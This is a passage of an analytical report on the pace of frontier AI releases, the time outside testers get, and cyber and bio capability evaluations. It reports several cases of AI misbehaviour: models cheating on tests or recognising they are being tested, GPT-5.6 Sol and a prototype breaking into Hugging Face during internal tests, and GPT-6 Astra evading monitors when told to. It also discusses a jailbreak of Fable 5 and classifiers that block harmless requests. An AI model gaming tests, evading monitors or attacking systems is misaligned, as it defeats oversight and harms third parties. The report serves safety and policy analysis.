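In *The Release Clock*, Segreto dismisses release frequency on its own as "marketing noise" and proposes tracking the size of each advance as well. On Epoch AI's index, each new record beat the previous one by an average of 1.8 points in 2025 and 1.9 points in 2026. The best public models have therefore improved by about the same amount each time, at slightly shorter intervals. These figures exclude models that developers kept from the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

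### How long outside testers had

Developers test their own models and also invite outsiders to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before launch. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the public statements about how long these outsiders had. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it and asks readers to consult the original sources. Most of the quotations come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests, and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models.

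| Model | Released | Testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks; accounts differ |
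| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The drop from months to days is real in that nobody has documented months of outside access for a recent model, but the first two rows describe a different kind of work. OpenAI recruited experts to explore GPT-4 over a long period while it was still changing the model, and did not say how long each expert had access. METR and the government institutes run prepared tests on a nearly finished version. METR's own testing time rose from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. The UK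 institute's time with Anthropic's models rose from less than a week to eight days, then fell to three working days.

These windows are short even by policymakers' standards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most tests of systemic risk. Of the recent models in the table, only GPT-5 is known to have met that figure. METR received its first version of the model exactly four weeks before the launch and tested it for three of those weeks.

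Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. It had received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release, and a second on 26 January.

Short intervals between releases don't fully explain the short testing periods. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so the UK institute's three working days of testing took up a small part of that interval. A developer can also give testers its next model while it is still selling the current one. Fable 5 came out only 12 days after Opus 4.8, yet Anthropic reported that its own staff, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. How long testers get depends on when a developer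 considers a model ready to share and how long it is willing to wait before releasing it. Competition may lead developers to share models sooner but also to release them after a shorter wait.

The public record has large gaps. Many developers mention outside tests without saying how long they lasted. miclchen found one entry for Google, which gave testers Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, and none for Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Testers who get access seven days before launch may have less than seven days to do useful work, since they may need time to set up and the developer needs time to read the results. They may also test a different version from the one customers get.

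By July 2026 testers were complaining publicly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days for testing, down from weeks. Testers often shared a single connection to the model, and the developer capped the number of requests, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had. Bigger tests also needed more computing power. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder hacking test might require buying details of unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

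Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short windows and limited access to the fact that developers share their unreleased models voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested, a problem that more time would not necessarily solve.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that outside tests should happen during training, because a badly behaved model could do harm inside the company before release. His argument concerns malfunction more than misuse. Unless someone steals a model or an insider abuses it, people who want to do harm with it still get access only when it is released.

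### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Four launches in 2026 did not follow the usual schedule. They show how companies and governments used the extra time, but they aren't a fair test of whether delay reduces misuse. Developers and governments delay models they already consider unusually dangerous, so a comparison with models released on time couldn't separate the effect of the delay from the danger of the model.

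Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said at the same time that it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected other developers, including less careful ones, to reach the same ability soon. It gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

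The restriction allowed time to repair software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples that maintainers had already repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had remained in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a code that hid the details from attackers but could later prove that the company had known them.

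Anthropic also wanted time to develop safeguards. It planned to try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model before offering the public anything as capable as Mythos Preview. It released such a model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before that launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards.

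The restriction also disadvantaged defenders outside the programme, who had to protect their own systems without the best tool for finding flaws. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* on the day of the announcement that the restriction was necessary to give the industry time to prepare.

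How much harm it prevented is unknown. An attacker might have found some of those flaws with Mythos Preview, with an older model, or not at all. Anthropic expected the work of defending software to take years, but the head start was much shorter. On 26 June OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview in one test of writing exploits. It made Sol generally available, with safeguards, on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic's announcement.

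### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign users, including its own foreign employees, which led it to suspend both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented and reported that it came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

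Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak Amazon had found as little more than asking the model to read some software and repair any flaws. The government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic had heard the evidence only orally. The statement called the flaws the model found minor and already known. Anthropic's account of 30 June added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

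Anthropic gave the same problems to other models to test whether Fable 5 had provided help that they could not. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. If this is right, the order removed very little marginal risk, because a malicious user could have got the same help elsewhere for eight months. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others could check it because most of the models were publicly available.

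In explaining the jailbreak, Anthropic said that its classifiers block clearly dangerous and ambiguous requests, as well as many that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It distinguished a jailbreak that gets a few harmless answers from within this margin from a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it expected that somebody eventually would.

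Anthropic objected to the standard and the procedure but did not dispute that governments should be able to stop unsafe launches. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. It wanted a transparent and fair process, written into law and based on technical facts.

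The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

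Anthropic also made several promises. Government testers would get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and a team would watch for reported jailbreaks around the clock. It began work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, based on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
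- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can someone find or learn it?

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on future releases and to tell the government about malicious activity.

The public lost access for 19 days because of these changes. Partners who used Mythos 5 to protect software also lost access, and only a group of US organisations regained it earlier, on 26 June. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Meanwhile, two Chinese developers released models, Moonshot with Kimi K2.7 Code on the day of the order and Z.AI with GLM-5.2 four days later.

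Anthropic could probably have trained the classifier without taking the model offline, since developers routinely update safeguards while a model is in use. The order may have made Anthropic work faster, or make promises it wouldn't otherwise have made. Neither company nor government has described an attack that used Amazon's technique in the three days before the suspension, but three days is too short a period to conclude that there would have been none in the next 19 days.

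### GPT-5.6, June and July 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June to make such interventions more orderly. Companies could voluntarily show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before its wider release, as Fortune (2026) reported. Officials had until August to work out a classified process for testing hacking ability and to decide which models it would cover, but GPT-5.6 was ready before they had finished.

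OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but it did not expect the conditions that followed. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that only about 20 companies could use the three GPT-5.6 models when the preview opened on 26 June, and that the government had approved each company. Epoch AI dates the general release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened.

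OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want it to become routine. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that the arrangement kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it was not the company's "preferred long term model", according to a memo cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wide release while it helped the government design a repeatable process.

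Some of the most intensive work on safeguards came before the staggered launch. OpenAI had already used over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and spent several weeks attacking and repairing its defences. The preview gave human experts more time to do the same. It also let OpenAI see how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work, which a company can learn only from real users. The preview's users, about 20 approved companies, could report needless refusals, but OpenAI could learn little about misuse from them because none had much reason to attempt it.

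Thirteen days is enough to repair a specific jailbreak or let a few companies start updating their own software early, but a large organisation may need months to update all its systems. OpenAI would still have had its classifiers, account monitoring and month of talks with the government if nobody had requested the preview. The effect of the staggered launch can't be separated from the effects of these measures, so even a complete record of later misuse wouldn't show how much the 13 days had helped.

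A limit on customers could not address the danger from OpenAI's internal tests, during which GPT-5.6 Sol and other models broke into Hugging Face in July.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. GPT-5.6 Sol had been working with a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability. The classifiers that protect its public products were also off. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it had never planned to release.

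Astra, a different model, had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. Under its policy, that rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Unlike in the two June cases, OpenAI chose this delay itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

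Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had gone further, with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

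Accounts differ slightly on why OpenAI paused the training. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in prompted the pause. In its post, OpenAI named both the break-in and the early results for Astra, but it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, fits AsiaOne's account better, because it states that the company paused the training after the incident to make its training systems more secure.

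OpenAI used the time to separate risky programs from the internet and from its other systems. It also expanded automated monitoring of models during training and tests, so that staff would receive an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These measures mainly address malfunction. They would help contain another model that attacked a company without being told to, but they do little to stop a paying customer who wants to use a model for an attack.

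Other changes were meant to reduce misuse. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking, and in OpenAI's jailbreak tests its refusal rate was 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model behaved more cautiously with accounts that looked risky. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give other vetted defenders access later.

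The large training run resumed on 28 August, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had access at first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow "in the coming days". This was a short lead compared with that of Project Glasswing's partners, who had Mythos Preview for more than two months before Fable 5 came out. The limit on Astra's hacking abilities was a longer-lasting protection, because it stayed in place when ordinary customers got the model.

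The extra weeks also did not solve every problem OpenAI knew about. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the model, acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still released Astra because it broke security rules less often than Sol in ordinary tests.

The new precautions delayed the company's research and used computing power, with monitoring adding roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. The safeguards would also sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not follow with its own pause and considered its existing safeguards sufficient to avoid one. Both companies had adopted the word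 "pacing" for slower or staggered releases, but neither had stopped development.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning. It had never announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unclear. Its policy also required stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical, even without the Hugging Face break-in. Without a pause, some of the work might therefore have happened on the same schedule, and some might have waited until after the launch.

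## Capability tests compared across release dates

Testers give a new model the same tasks as its predecessors to measure how much more it can do. Epoch AI's index combines many abilities, most of them harmless, so tests of hacking, biology and chemistry are more informative about misuse. Testers usually run the hacking tests with safeguards off, to measure the risk the model would pose without them.

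### How AISI estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length means the time a human expert would need, however long the model takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking in four steps, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes:

1. AISI assigns a length to each task in a set of self-contained exercises, such as taking a program apart to find a weakness or breaking into a website. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
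2. Each model attempts the tasks, using at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on each one.
3. AISI relates the model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes.
4. AISI takes the most capable models of each period and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. The doubling time is how long the curve takes to double.

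The approach comes from METR, which relates success to length with a curve of this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a 15-minute horizon at 80%. Horizons at different reliability levels are therefore not comparable, but they double at the same rate if *b* stays constant.

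In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both levels of reliability. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months at 80% reliability. The later estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Part of the difference may come from the starting date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also gives a doubling time of about eight months, but it goes back to early 2023 and calls the figure an upper bound.

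Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The tasks had become too easy to settle the question. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI had few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable, but it makes them understate what models can do. They probably understate the rate of progress too, because the newest models gain the most from extra tokens.

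The trend is also based on only a few models, though the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

A set of tasks with so few long ones can't reliably measure a step as small as the 34% between releases two months apart in the earlier worked example. But some steps are much larger. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks in AISI's advanced set, GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time, and GPT-5.5, released 49 days later, succeeded 71.4% of the time. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that this is within the margin of error of GPT-5.5's result.

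### Other estimates of the doubling time

METR first estimated that the length of software tasks models could finish was doubling about every seven months. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied the method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans only six minutes. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed weaknesses in that estimate. Models had one attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, where contestants must retrieve a hidden piece of text.

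Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models' offensive cyber capabilities using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of task models can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% reliability on tasks that take human experts about three hours. That is 30 times the six minutes Peters found about seven months earlier, but the two studies used different tasks and human timings, so models may not have improved that much.

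| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Hacking | Five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
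| METR, as AISI calculates it | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The METR figure leaves out Mythos Preview. Including it shortens the doubling time to four months.

The estimates that start in 2024 range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, although the researchers used different tasks. All three use METR's method and test many of the same models, so they are not fully independent. If the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for models, all three estimates will share the error. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily finish others that people find hard.

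A model's horizon also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. When Lyptus Research raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens per task to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If horizons double every 5.7 months, the same gain from new models would take about ten months.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack links many tasks together, so AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models still struggled with one such range in 2025, usually failing after the easiest of its first three stages.

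The Last Ones is a test range that simulates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, versus 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

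By July, the best closed models were finishing The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts and averaging 28.5 steps, according to a joint British and American assessment cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

These networks were easy targets because they had weaknesses that AISI had planted, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted way in. The aim, according to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to test whether models can find and exploit a route through a company network that has passed a security review. The range took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed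 the design.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
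| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An earlier AISI result for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, which Digital Watch reported, was two of ten.

The median successful attack on the Zero Energy range took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

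If the 12 runs are a fair sample, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra's result is less certain because it excludes unfinished runs, some of which might have failed.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after it made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available, and in that interval the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100%. The underlying skill may have improved more gradually, because small gains at each step multiply over a long attack. If the model can't retry failed steps, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 98% raises its chance of completing a 32-step attack from 3% to 52%. A developer that releases models in small increments therefore can't be sure that the danger will grow gradually.

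AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the tests ran with cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not apply to the models as the public uses them. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave unintended access to part of it. The models still had to find the rest of the route themselves, but the result is weaker evidence that they could get into such a network from outside.

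*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52% against Sol's 51%. Attackers need that skill only when a security team is watching the network, which is why the lack of defenders matters. GPT-6 Astra could not break into Irregular's fully hardened targets, but it compromised AISI's network, which followed many recommended security practices. The two testers' results therefore depend partly on how well each target was protected.

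### Gains without a new release

AISI's two results for Mythos Preview came from different checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different points in its development. The later checkpoint doubled the number of successes on The Last Ones and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that large gains in capability don't always require the release of a new model.

Each version had only ten attempts, so the gain on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two versions had been equally good and their nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the earlier version would have had three or fewer about 18% of the time. However, three successes on a range that no model had finished before make a real improvement more likely.

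Capability can also rise after release because people learn to use a model better, for example by improving its scaffold, the software around it that gives it instructions and tools. In tests for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used.

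The number of launches therefore does not fully measure how attackers' capabilities change. Existing models could become more capable even if new releases were paused, since outsiders could still improve their scaffolds or spend more on tokens. A developer can also update a model without changing its name. Testers would have to retest released models periodically to keep a misuse assessment accurate.

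### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. AISI's basic hacking tasks have been saturated since at least February 2026, with every current frontier model solving all of them. In late 2023, models succeeded at less than 9% of its apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with under a year of experience. No model completed an expert-level task until 2025.

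OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym. One possible reason for the gap is that models had seen discussions of the older vulnerabilities in training, but the rebuilt test may also be harder. Either way, the perfect score did not mean that Astra could exploit every vulnerability.

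Saturation is a particular problem when comparing releases. Once every new model scores 100%, the test can't measure further improvement, and if testers switch to a harder test, scores drop even though the models are better. Testers can solve this by also running older models on the new test, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. This takes extra testing time and requires developers to keep the older models available.

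From 10 to 13 November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the range, but it did not publish the results until 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. When releases are close together, published scores may always lag behind the models people are using.

### Biology and chemistry

Biology and chemistry tests mostly measure knowledge and advice, because a language model can't carry out laboratory work on its own. AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as laboratory techniques and experimental design. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The table shows when a model first beat experts on three of AISI's tests.

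| Test | Expert score | First model to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Written questions about failed experiments | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Questions about laboratory images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |

In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts on the biology questions. By 2025, the best scored about 60% above them, which implies a score of around 61%. On questions about failed experiments, the best by then scored almost 90% above the experts, at roughly 83% compared with 44%. Every frontier model AISI had tested by then could outperform experts at this kind of troubleshooting.

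AISI also graded step-by-step laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. Models first wrote workable instructions in late 2024, and AISI checked some of them in a real laboratory. Models were weaker at work that required many correct steps in sequence. They could retrieve the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in ordinary research, but struggled to complete the design.

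These results have two important limits. Language models graded much of the work, and AISI is still trying to improve the reliability of that grading. The series also ends in October 2025, so it can't show whether more frequent launches in 2026 brought faster progress in biology.

Another widely used test, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting while leaving out explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 beat most virology experts on this test in 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions and places Beam among the best performers. The full test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images, so that comparison covers only 107. A text-only score for one release can't be compared directly with a full score for another. The companion Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens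 that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons, but it too measures knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

A more direct comparison across releases comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, who gave 12 commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026 the same 3,773 multiple-choice questions. They turned the answers into an ability score using this formula:

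chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + *e*^−(*ability* − *difficulty*))

The 0.25 allows for guessing among four options. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly. The raw percentages are easier to read and put the models in nearly the same order within each subject.

| Model, oldest first in each family | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
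| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.7% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% |

The latest model in each family, including DeepSeek's open-weight models, scores higher on this test than the earliest, but the gain from one release to the next varies greatly. GPT-5.5, released 49 days after GPT-5.4, scored 19 points higher on AISI's expert hacking tasks, but only 1.5 points higher in biology and 2.4 in chemistry on this test. The scales are different, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the same release can add a lot to one kind of misuse risk and little to another.

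Scores also did not rise with every release. Claude's biology score fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, and its chemistry score fell between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. These drops do not necessarily reflect lost knowledge, because Jin and colleagues tested the models through ordinary commercial access, with safeguards in place, and counted an empty reply as a wrong answer. In a separate part of the study, the three Opus models returned empty replies in 68% to 79% of exchanges, apparently because of filters. If filters also removed some answers to the knowledge questions, the scores would understate the models' knowledge.

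Most of the questions are about basic science. Only 304 deal specifically with hazards, and 265 of those are about chemistry, so the test barely measures knowledge specific to biological weapons. The models rank in a similar order on the 304 hazard questions alone, but their accuracy is 3.8 points lower on average. FUSE also has no human expert baseline.

Jin and colleagues then gave each model 200 open-ended questions. Another language model graded each answer that was not a refusal, on a 100-point scale, for how useful it would be to someone planning harm. The averages ranged only from 69 to 78 across the 12 models. In each family with several models, the latest scored higher than the earliest, by 8.6 points for Claude, 3.2 for GPT and 2.8 for DeepSeek. Human experts' grades were on average 18.4 points lower than the automated judge's, so the scores are better for ranking models than for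 measuring danger. The link between a model's knowledge and the severity of its answers was too weak to be statistically reliable with only 12 models.

### New weaknesses in cryptography

Some of the strongest evidence of capability comes from real discoveries rather than tests with known answers. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the announcement, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards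 to the first half of 2027.

The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit's account of a Financial Times report, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older, weaker form of RSA with 1024-bit keys.

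Neither time-horizon measurements nor cyber-range tests would have predicted these particular discoveries. They happened before release, so slower launches would not have prevented them. Keeping the models and methods private gives others time to replace vulnerable systems, but that protection may not last long. Two companies reached such results separately, which suggests that other developers with similarly capable models could too.

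### Why a higher score does not mean as much more harm

These tests mainly help estimate one factor in the formula for expected harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Even for that factor, the test conditions differ from those of a real attack. A criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get past its safeguards and then any security team at the target.

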